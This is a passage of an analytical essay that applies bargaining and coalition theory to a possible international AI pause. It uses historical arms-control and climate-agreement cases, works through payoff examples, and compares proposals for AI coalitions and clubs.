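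A group of six has more options, because five can continue without the sixth and still gain 10 each. They would need a separate penalty worth more than 6 a round to deter a member from leaving. In the thermal fax paper cartel, Mitsubishi tried to penalise producers by cutting off their supply if they would not keep to the recommended prices. A country that controls chips or access to its market could penalise one member in a similar way while the others continued the pause.

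Two members can also use such penalties if they have other dealings with each other. Oye calls this issue linkage, and suggests it for cases where a breach of the main agreement would leave no later round to respond in. The threat deters a breach only if the offender values those dealings more than what it would gain from the breach. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI might accept a long trade dispute to get it.

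Dividing an agreement into smaller steps also reduces what a cheat can gain. In Oye's example, a buyer is less likely to be cheated on a thirty-billion-dollar oil deal if it pays in instalments as the oil arrives. Two AI powers could begin with a three-month pause and renew it after each inspection. If one side were caught cheating, the other would have lost at most three months.

Compensation is a milder response than ending the pause. A developer that exceeded its limit on computing power could give up the same amount in the next quarter, much as the vitamin A producers bought from those they had outsold. This would suit an accidental overrun, but it would do much less about a secret training run, because the developer would still have the model.

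## Measuring each actor's power to hold out

The parties have to settle an agreement's terms before anyone can monitor compliance, and an actor whose consent is essential can refuse until the terms improve. It can gain more by refusing when the others would get less from an agreement without it.

### Inclusive and exclusive groups

A lobby for lower taxes is an inclusive group, in Olson's terms. One company's tax cut doesn't reduce another's, so the lobby welcomes any company in the industry that will help pay. Companies that fix prices form an exclusive group, because customers will buy only so much at the higher price and the companies must divide those sales among themselves.

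If a company stays out of the tax lobby, the lobby loses only that company's contribution, but a company that stays out of the price agreement can keep expanding its output until those that hold the price up sell nothing. Price-fixers therefore want as few companies in the industry as possible, but they usually need every remaining one to take part. For this reason, Olson expected much harder bargaining in groups like theirs, which he called exclusive groups.

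The same AI developers form an inclusive group when they want to share safety methods and a largely exclusive one when they want to pause.

A pause still has an inclusive side, because the lower risk is a public good. The exclusive side is the business and the lead that an outsider can take, and the outsider's capacity limits how much it can take. Olson noted that one holdout need not ruin a price agreement if its costs rise steeply as it produces more. A developer with few spare chips is similarly limited. Suppose five developers pause and their customers would spend 50 a month on newer models elsewhere, but the outsider only has enough chips to serve 10 of that. The five lose 10 a month and may still think the pause is worthwhile. If the pause lasts long enough for the outsider to build more data centres, they could lose the full 50 a month.

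Limited capacity offers less protection between rival states. A government could feel threatened by a rival's single very capable system even if the rival had too few chips to sell access widely.

### What one refusal can cost

In the earlier six-actor example, each actor that restrains itself gives every actor a benefit of 4 and takes a loss of its own. The table shows how the damage one actor can do by refusing depends on k, the smallest number of actors that gain by acting together.

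| Cost of restraint | k | Each gets if all six join | Each of the other five gets if one refuses | Refusals needed to block any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 22 | 6 | 2 | 0, because they give up | 1 |

If a deal among n actors needs at least k of them to join, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. A small group can therefore be more vulnerable to holdouts than a large one. When a deal needs both of two actors, either can block it, but when it needs only forty of sixty, blocking it takes 21 refusals.

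When restraint lowers an actor's payoff by 10, the other actors can replace a holdout. Suppose three actors are about to begin restraint and one of them demands a payment. The other two can turn to any of the three outsiders, each of which would get 2 by completing the group and nothing if no group formed. But each outsider would rather let someone else complete the group, because it would then get 12 without restraining itself. The actors are therefore more likely to lose time waiting for one another than to pay a large bribe.

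A replaceable actor can still ask to be paid for joining. If five actors are already restraining themselves, a sixth would add 4 to each of their payoffs by joining, or 20 in total, and would lose 6 itself. Any total payment between 6 and 20 would leave everyone better off. If the five refuse to pay, each keeps its current payoff of 10.

When the loss from restraint is 22, the five cannot gain from a deal without the sixth. A deal among all six would yield a total gain of 12, or 2 each, but any one of them could block it by refusing. A holdout could offer to keep 11.5 for itself and leave each of the others 0.1, which would still be slightly better for them than no deal.

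But all six can make the same threat. If each demanded half of the 12, their demands would add up to 36. Olson thought that a group needing a pledge from every member had no chance of succeeding, because each could hold out for bribes. That seems too pessimistic for six actors that know one another well, since an equal split is an obvious place to settle. But he identified a real dilemma for anyone drafting an agreement. If the agreement can go ahead without some of the actors, each has a reason to leave the burden to the others. Requiring everyone to join removes that temptation but gives each of them a veto.

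### How the parties might divide the gains

A common benchmark for parties with equal bargaining power is to give each what it would get without a deal and split the rest equally. If party i would get dᵢ without a deal, all n parties together would get D without one, and the deal is worth S in total, then party i receives

dᵢ + (S − D)/n

In the example, S is 12 and nobody gets anything without a deal, so each actor receives 2. Suppose instead that one actor is ahead and expects to gain 6 from an unrestrained race, while the other five expect nothing. That leaves 6 of the 12 to split equally, so the leader ends up with 7 and each of the others with 1. Restraint gives the leader only 2, so each of the others has to transfer 1 to it. The transfer might take the form of money, shared technology or a looser limit for the leader.

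The deal is worth only 12, so the others could not offer the leader enough if it expected 13 from racing. The deal would also fail if two actors each expected 7, although it could satisfy either one alone. This can happen even if they are competing for a prize that at most one of them can win.

An actor also has a reason to exaggerate what it expects from a race. If it expects nothing but convinces the others that it expects 6, it gets 7 instead of 2. The others may not believe it until it shows that it can bear a long delay.

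### Bargaining first and enforcing afterwards

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that states nearly always have to bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. Many scholars had treated choosing an agreement and preventing cheating as separate kinds of problem.

In his model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which is better. Two AI powers could be in this position if the leader wanted to freeze development immediately and the other wanted to catch up first. Each state can hold out until the other gives way, but both are worse off while they have no deal. Once one gives way, they face a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

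A long future makes that deal easier to enforce, as it did for cartels. It also makes the better deal more valuable, and so worth a longer wait. Suppose that, compared with accepting its worse deal, each state loses 5 a year with no deal and gains 1 a year with its better deal. If the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, gaining 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today.

A state that waits loses 5 a year, and the better deal is worth 10 to it, so it breaks even if its rival gives way at a rate of 0.5 a year (0.5 × 10 = 5). When both states give way at that rate, they take a year on average to agree, and the chance of a deal within the first year is 63 per cent. If they discount the future by only 5 per cent, the better deal is worth 20, so each gives way at half the rate and the average wait doubles to two years. These figures are for the slowest outcome in the model. In other outcomes,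 one state may give way at once.

States may wait even longer if neither knows how much delay hurts the other. A state proves that it can withstand delay by holding out. In another version of the model, the better deal is again worth an extra 1 a year, but a state can lose anywhere from 1 to 2 for each year it waits, and each state knows only its own loss. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that loses 2 a year gives way immediately. A state that loses 1.5 holds out for up to four years, and one that loses 1.2 for up to eleven.

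Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, so a holdout that takes nearly everything may get a deal that soon collapses. In the six-actor example with a cost of 22, a member that cheats gets 20 for one round, then nothing if the others stop cooperating. A member getting 2 a round under the agreement will stay if it values each round at least 0.9 times as much as the one before. If a holdout has left it only 0.1 a round, that figure rises to 0.995.

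The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. If they can do so and each knows how much holding out hurts the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know this, a longer future may or may not cause more delay. Fearon acknowledges this. He offers historical illustrations instead of a systematic test because a government's patience is very hard to measure.

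He also warns against judging the problem only from negotiations that took place. Governments that expect everyone to cheat may never negotiate seriously, so the talks that historians study will mostly be ones in which enforcement looked possible. In those talks, the terms are likely to be the main obstacle.

### Three nuclear powers and the number of inspections

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 on a ban on all nuclear tests. A moratorium on testing accompanied the talks until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the slow progress largely to verification. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,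 expected them to spy and, as Fearon recounts, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that "you can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese".

Much of the dispute was about how many inspections a year each side would allow. The table combines figures from Burr and Montford and from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
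| November 1961 | 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Khrushchev again accepted some inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, but the Soviet Union did not raise its offer.

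A rough calculation suggests that the difference between seven and three inspections mattered somewhat. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that it could not matter much to either country. American officials had chosen 20 inspections to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test with 20 inspections, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

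The number of inspections therefore affected both enforcement and who had to make concessions, so this case does not cleanly separate Fearon's two stages. More than three parties could also refuse. A treaty needed the US Senate's approval, and Burr and Montford judge that US military chiefs could have blocked it by testifying against it.

The Soviet delegation walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings. During 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons.

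Agreement came quickly once the parties gave up on banning underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory. The final talks began in Moscow on 15 July 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. On 25 July the negotiators initialled a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

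But narrowing the deal was not enough. The United States proposed a limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had made both sides more eager for progress, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese government.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty went ahead without them because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gained from it anyway. But it did little to slow the arms race between the superpowers, who routinely tested weapons underground instead.

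Both sides may also have been holding out for a better position in the wider Cold War. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Some historians conclude that American officials preferred an arms race to any possible agreement. Fearon instead reads the memo as a decision to bear the cost of the race until the Soviet Union offered better terms. Similarly, a government that rejects every AI proposal could oppose restraint or be waiting for a better offer, and observers can't tell which from its refusals alone.

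### Five navies and their battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty took much less time. The conference opened on 12 November 1921, and the United States proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its stated purpose was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It required the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap 70 existing or planned capital ships between them and set these limits.

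| Power | Capital ships, tons | Share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which its naval planners considered the minimum for winning a war against the United States. Japan had some power to hold out, because the Americans were unlikely to limit their fleet while Japan built freely. But failure to reach an agreement would have hurt Japan badly, since American industry could have outbuilt it.

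The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, credits American codebreakers with discovering during the conference that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking. The Americans could therefore wait for Japan to give way. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific.

France first demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships. Its prime minister, Aristide Briand, accepted the lower limit but refused to make similar cuts in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines. He called these ships defensive in a reply to the Americans, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The powers set no limit on the total tonnage of these ships. They limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size.

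When the United States called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to limit smaller ships, France and Italy declined to take part. In a reply published by the U.S. State Department, the French government explained that a few navies could settle the question of battleships because practically nobody else had any, but that lighter ships concerned every navy in the world. Extending the agreement to more weapons therefore gave more countries a claim to be consulted.

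The three powers that did attend failed to agree. TIME reported that the Americans could accept either Britain's high total or Japan's low one, but Britain and Japan were too far apart. Britain and the United States eventually agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis, but not on how large the ships should be. Five years earlier, five powers had reached an agreement on battleships. Cruisers were not limited until another conference, in London in 1930, where the negotiators spent nearly two months finding a formula for Japan.

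On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito objected to the system of ratios and wrote that Japan had invited the other powers to give notice jointly. None had agreed. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936, but without Japan and Italy it had little effect.

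Japan's departure fits Fearon's point that lopsided deals are hard to enforce. Many Japanese officers and nationalists resented the 60 per cent limit from the beginning. But Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, wanted to stay in the treaty because he thought the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. The ratio looked better to those who expected Japan to lose a naval race than to those who expected it to do well.

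The conference itself fits the model less obviously. The powers expected the limits to last for many years, which should have encouraged them to hold out, yet they settled within three months. Knowing Japan's true position probably helped the Americans avoid a longer standoff. That would be consistent with the version of the model in which secrecy causes delay, though one conference isn't enough to confirm it.

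### Recognising a holdout and reducing its power

An actor has the most power to hold out when the others have no substitute for it. Drafters can test for this by checking whether the others would still gain from the agreement without that actor. If so, the drafters can lower the participation threshold, the number of members needed for the agreement to take effect. In the six-actor example with a cost of 10, a threshold of four would let the agreement take effect even if two actors refused to join.

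A credible threat to go ahead without an actor can also make that actor less willing to wait. In Fearon's example, France and Germany suggested during negotiations over the Single European Act of 1986 that they might form a free trade area without Britain. This kind of threat doesn't work against an indispensable actor, such as any of the six when restraint costs 22.

A narrower deal can make an actor less indispensable. Suppose the six drop the costliest part of their agreement, perhaps its limits on research. Each actor's cost falls from 22 to 10, while the benefit that each actor's restraint gives to everyone falls from 4 to 3. Then k falls from 6 to 4, and if all six join, each gets 8 instead of 2. But the agreement reduces the risk by less, so the benefit to each actor before costs falls from 24 to 18. Rivalry may also move to whatever the parties left out, as it did to cruisers and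 underground tests. If they limit large training runs but exempt research, developers will probably put more effort into research.

A second sign of holdout power is that an actor loses little from delay. A developer that is already ahead and gaining may lose little from another six months of talks, while one that fears an accident or is falling behind may lose a lot. Negotiators can make holding out less attractive by agreeing on an interim step. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth an extra 1 a year to a state, and delay loses it 5 a year. If the agreement lasts one year, the state would lose more than it could gain by holding out for longer than about ten weeks. If the agreement is permanent and the better deal is worth an extra 10 in total, the state might hold out for up to two years.

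But an interim step can also remove the pressure to reach a full agreement. The nuclear testing moratorium gave the nuclear powers some of the benefits of a treaty for almost three years, which may have made delay easier to accept, and then it collapsed with nothing to replace it. A short agreement with a fixed end date is less likely to have this effect, but each renewal gives every essential member another chance to demand more for staying in.

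A deadline helps only if the parties believe that missing it will hurt them. In the Kennedy Round of international trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

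An actor can also hold out for concessions on other issues, especially if it controls something the others need, such as advanced chips or minerals. In 1922, Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for limits on Pacific bases. In 1963, the Soviet Union tried to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact, but the American and British negotiators gave the idea only token support, and Khrushchev signed anyway. The others can reasonably refuse to discuss an actor's additional demands if it seems to want the agreement for its own sake, but if it would lose from the agreement, a concession on another issue may be the easiest way to bring it in.

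## Choosing how many members to start with

Every essential member can hold out for better terms, so negotiators have a reason to start with as few members as possible and add others later. A minilateral agreement includes only the parties that matter most to a problem. It is called a club if its members also get benefits that outsiders don't, or if they penalise outsiders.

### The case for a small core

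By 2009, governments had not concluded a global trade deal since 1994, when 123 countries agreed to create the World Trade Organization. The journalist Moisés Naím argued in *Minilateralism* that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He put this number at about 20 for climate change, because 20 countries produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation.

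Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, so by that measure the number for AI would be two. Lim (2025) defines minilateralism by the large influence of a small membership, but leaves open how much influence is enough. The answer depends on the problem. If 20 countries halved their emissions, the climate would benefit whatever the others did. But an AI pause that covered 90 per cent of computing power could still fail if one developer in the other 10 per cent reached the banned capability.

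The same argument was popular in climate policy. Falkner (2015) reports that, before the Paris climate conference, more and more analysts wanted small groups to replace or supplement the UN talks. One of them, David Victor, saw practical benefits in building agreements around the core interests of fewer countries.

Much of the cooperation inside large agreements may also happen in small groups. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political scientist Miles Kahler with coining "minilateralism" in 1992. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), Kahler described how the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945 kept the requirements for joining low enough for poor and weak countries to meet. But *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) cites him for the view that multilateral cooperation generally works only in small groups of countries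 that cooperate intensively. In world trade talks, for example, members extended the tariff cuts they negotiated to every other member. Small countries could therefore benefit without offering much, and large countries accepted this because negotiating separately with each country would have been too much trouble.

AI developers could run a testing standard or an incident database the same way, with a few doing most of the work and others joining with little effort. A pause is harder to organize this way because outsiders can exploit it.

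### What outsiders can object to

Naím expected countries left out of the talks to call them undemocratic. He answered that any country willing to follow the founders' rules should be free to join. Newcomers would still have to accept rules they didn't write.

*Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that a small group's rules may conflict with a broader treaty its members have already signed. Naím's test also doesn't settle who chooses the members. The post also quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thought no institution could fully address the biggest international problems without China, India, Russia and Brazil.

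The founders can also impose burdens on countries that had no say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would create an executive council with two initial members, the United States and China. A hospital system in Brazil that wanted more than 16 advanced chips in one place would have to accept monitoring under rules that Brazil could not veto. Brazil would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but it might have chosen a different balance between that risk and useful medical AI.

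Outsiders can weaken an agreement even if they accept its purpose. By 1989 only fourteen developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, although they included three of the countries likely to become the largest users of CFCs. If the other developing countries had expanded CFC production, they could have undone part of the founders' cuts.

### Why a demanding agreement loses members

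Countries can leave a treaty if they do better outside it, and no world government will stop them. Barrett (1994) studied which environmental agreements could survive under these conditions. He concluded that such agreements could do little when many countries shared a resource.

An agreement with m members is stable if it meets two conditions. Let M(m) be what each member gets and N(m) what each outsider gets. No member wants to leave if

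M(m) ≥ N(m − 1)

and no outsider wants to join if

N(m) ≥ M(m + 1)

A simplified version with six equal actors shows why membership stays small. Each unit of restraint is worth 2 to every actor, including the one that supplies it. An actor gives up 1 to supply its first unit, 3 for its second, 5 for its third and so on. Without an agreement, each actor supplies only one unit, because it would give up 3 to gain 2 from a second, and everyone ends up with a net gain of 11. A group of three counts the benefit to all its members, so it values a unit at 6 and each member supplies three.

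| Members | Units from each member | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 35 |
| 5 | 5 | 27 | 35 | 51 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 51 | – |

All six would be best off together, at 36 each, but any one of them could get 51 by leaving. Membership settles at two or three. If a member leaves a group of four, it cuts its own restraint from four units to one, which saves it 15. The other three each cut back from four units to three. Total restraint, including one unit from each outsider, falls from 18 units to 12, so the member that left loses only 12. The other three could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone leaves, but the threat isn't credible because they would do better by continuing as a group of three.

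A stable group achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain from full cooperation. With six actors, full cooperation would raise each actor's payoff by 25, and a group of three brings an average gain of 8, about a third as much. With 20 actors, full cooperation would raise each payoff by 361, but the stable group still has only two or three members, and a group of three brings an average gain of about 11, or 3 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

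FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that a few countries can probably gain a lot by cooperating, while many countries can sustain cooperation only when they gain little from it. Its example of a success is the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty.

An agreement can keep more members if it requires less of each one. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction as a choice between broad but shallow agreements and deep but narrow ones. In the example, suppose each member counts only two-fifths of the benefit that its restraint brings to the other members. Six members then supply three units each instead of six, and each gets 27. A member that left would also get 27, so very slightly easier terms would keep all six. Together they supply 18 units, compared with 12 when three members cooperate fully and three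 actors stay out.

*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) similarly finds that, for a public good that builds up over time, membership can be large and can grow if the members cooperate only partly.

Partial cooperation suits AI safety research better than it suits a pause. Half as much research may bring half the benefit, but developers that go half as far past a dangerous capability have still passed it. A sharp danger threshold could also help hold an agreement together. If one member's departure would cause a catastrophe for everyone, that member has a strong reason to stay, but only if it believes the threshold exists and expects its own project to be as dangerous as anyone else's.

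### Making it costly to stay out

A penalty for outsiders affects how many members to start with. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, perhaps $25 a ton. Each member could reach that price with a tax or tradable permits. All members would charge the same percentage tariff on every import from countries outside the club.

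Nordhaus tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, all other high-income countries join at $25 a ton and the United States must decide whether to join. The table shows the annual US gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| | Lower climate damage | Cost of cutting emissions | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, United States outside | 7.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
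| No tariff, United States inside | 10.7 | −11.9 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff, United States outside | 7.3 | −0.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| 4 per cent tariff, United States inside | 10.7 | −11.9 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

Joining makes the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without the tariff and $44.1 billion better off with it. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion it gains from tariffs on countries that haven't joined. That gain disappears if everyone joins, so the last country to decide gains only by avoiding the penalty.

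Nordhaus then tried tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent with four carbon prices. These are some of the results.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All or nearly all |
| $50 | 2% | No stable membership, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable membership, about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

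A tariff that works for a modest emissions target fails for an ambitious one, because in this model the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. Raising the carbon price from $25 to $100 therefore multiplies that cost by about 16, while a given tariff hurts a country outside the club no more than before. It may hurt less, because fewer countries are in the club to charge it.

The six-actor example shows how a penalty can make a small club grow. Suppose each member can withhold trade worth 3 from every outsider without losing anything itself. When two have joined, a third actor gets 15 − 6 = 9 outside and 15 inside, so it joins. The fourth then gets 14 outside and 20 inside, and the fifth gets 23 outside and 27 inside, so they join too. The sixth gets 36 either way, so a slightly larger penalty would bring it in. If each member can withhold only 2, the club stops at four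 or five.

The model generously assumes that outsiders never retaliate, and Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. A club of two or three countries would have much less trading power than his larger ones, so outsiders might well impose their own tariffs in response. He also warned that tying climate policy to tariffs could seriously damage the trading system. His early models covered a single period, a limit he returned to in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

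Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent and the United States in 70 per cent. South Africa was the hardest to recruit, joining in only 45 per cent because its economy produces so much carbon. In AI, the developers closest to the frontier would give up the most by holding back, and a pause depends most on them.

### How the leader's power affects membership

The actors in Barrett's example are equal, but real agreements often have a leader. Stone, Slantchev and London modelled a dominant state that chooses the members and sets the effort they must make. This effort is the same for every member, but a larger state produces more of the public good with it. A small state's contribution makes little difference even to itself, so it is the first to leave when the leader asks for more effort.

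In one of their examples, a leader can form a group with five states of very different sizes. If it includes all five, it can ask for an effort of 13.89. If it drops the smallest, whose size is 0.02 compared with the leader's 0.86, it can ask the rest for 14.98, and the group produces about 6 per cent more.

Stone and colleagues find that a more powerful leader generally demands more and keeps a smaller group. When they increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 in simulations with many small states, the average effort it asked for rose by 59 per cent, and the members' share of the other states' total size fell from 44 to 32 per cent. Like the large developer in the monitoring tool example, a powerful leader can't credibly threaten to stop.

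The leader has two ways around this. It can fund an institution that detects cheating sooner, which lets it keep more members and ask more of them. Or it can exclude free riders from the benefits, and in the model every state then joins. The most powerful leaders prefer exclusion unless its drawbacks are very large. Stone and colleagues think the drawbacks were too large for the United States after 1945, because it needed strong allies against the Soviet Union.

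If computing power is a fair measure of size, the United States looks like a leader that would choose a small, exclusive AI club. It might accept a broader one if it needed allies' chip factories to compete with China. But a leader can make this choice only for benefits it can withhold from outsiders, such as chips, and not for a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Four designs for AI

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposal that Dario Amodei published in June 2026. Under it, democracies would coordinate their regulation and share advanced chips with trusted partners, with universal participation as a longer-term aim. The table compares this proposal with three earlier designs.

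| Design | First members | Benefits | Penalties | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | A coalition led by the United States and China | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Chip export controls, sanctions, visa bans, disruption of dangerous projects | As many countries as possible |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States, allied democracies and Western companies | Shared costs and access to the project's models | Others have less access to the newest chips | Larger training runs, then private and national projects fold in |
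| Amodei's coalition | Democracies | Shared chips and chip technology | Restricted access for adversaries | Eventually universal |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Mid-sized states | Frontier models and less dependence on the two leaders | Relies mainly on benefits | More pooled chips, researchers and data |

Only the MIRI proposal is mainly a restraint agreement. Amodei's would also let governments block dangerous models. The other two are projects for building AI, and they might make restraint easier or harder.

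The MIRI proposal includes both leading states from the start, but it also depends on countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could undermine the halt by selling to outsiders, and they are not among the council's first two members. The council can admit states with this kind of leverage, but the proposal keeps it small so that members can change the rules quickly, and each new member makes that harder.

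Belfield's project has the opposite problem, because it includes the chip suppliers and the leading US companies but leaves out China, whose developers are only months behind. The suppliers would also want something in return for joining. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and only consult its allies, as it does with the F-35 fighter jet. If Washington excluded them, they could threaten to build a rival project with their own chip factories, researchers and cheap electricity. He doubts the threat is very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China.

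Abecassis and colleagues want a project without the United States. They think mid-sized states have enough talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They also think customers in high-value industries want more reliable AI than the leaders offer. If the project succeeded, a pause would have to bind one more actor. The project's members might accept that because the alternative is to depend on American or Chinese systems, which the suppliers could withdraw or use against them. They could also promise from the start to follow any limits the two leaders accepted, which would give them a voice without adding another competitor.

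Nordhaus's four conditions for a successful club help assess whether chips or models could be the reward for joining. The members must share something valuable, each must gain more than it pays, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and none must want to leave. Chips meet the third condition fairly well because so few companies can make them. But withholding them costs the chipmakers sales, whereas a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it.

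Chips are also an awkward reward for restraint, because members would have to promise not to use them for the most valuable training runs. Members could still use them to run existing models for science, medicine and business, so the offer would appeal more to countries that want to use AI than to those that want to lead in it.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Threatening to continue would add no new penalty, so the inducement would have to be an offer to relax the controls. Such an offer is easier to imagine under MIRI's proposal, in which inspectors would watch how China used the chips, than under a coalition that aims partly to keep chips from China.

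Access to models is a weaker reward for joining while companies keep publishing open-weight models. If an outsider can download a model three months behind the best, staying out only sets it back three months. Restricting open releases would make membership more valuable, but it would also take useful models away from countries that had no part in the decision.

**Whether excluding China intensifies the race.** Belfield argues that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of spying would be too high. He would later offer rivals inspections and shared test results, but not membership. He expects an allied project with a clear lead to have less reason to cut corners on safety. He also expects it to alarm China less than a purely American project, because many governments would find it harder than one to keep a training run or a surprise attack secret.

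Those are good reasons for the United States to include its allies, but they don't show that China would stop racing. Belfield acknowledges that rivals could feel threatened and might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or threats of military strikes. Lim warns more generally that competing blocs make war more likely. A closed club would probably intensify the race if China expected to be left out permanently. Publishing a route to an inspection agreement, with conditions China could realistically meet, would make that less likely.

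### Should democracies go first?

Ryan argues that a coalition of democracies cannot govern risks that cross its borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every country, whatever their government. Inspectors also need access to the places where the risks are, and a coalition can grant access only to its own territory. Ryan recommends starting a UN process on verification before AI makes its next major leap.

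The objection on legitimacy is that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Many developing countries have weak defences against cyberattacks and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, so AI misuse could hurt them badly. Yet Ryan reads Amodei's essay as mentioning them only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to share. Ryan thinks this is especially awkward for democracies, whose claim to make the rules rests on letting others take part.

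Supporters of a coalition can reply that waiting for universal rules may mean having none. Ryan acknowledges a version of this argument. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan answers that because inspections are difficult, governments should start designing them earlier. That is reasonable, but in the meantime a democratic coalition could regulate its own companies, including the three leading American developers.

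The nuclear precedent partly supports both sides. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were for rivals as well as friends. But the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the treaty's text between themselves before other countries negotiated changes. This supports starting with a small group that includes the main rival, unlike a coalition of democracies.

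The choice also depends on what members agree to do. Democracies could adopt a common safety test by themselves and still make most of the world's leading models safer, but a lasting pause would need China.

### When to admit more members

An agreement's intended length helps determine how quickly it must add members. The MIRI proposal estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next actor caught up. On those figures, the United States could manage a three-month pause alone, a one-year pause would need China, and a five-year pause would need many other countries to join before its third year. The real intervals may be shorter, since some Chinese models have recently matched public American ones within about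 three months. A successful partnership of mid-sized states would also shorten the second interval.

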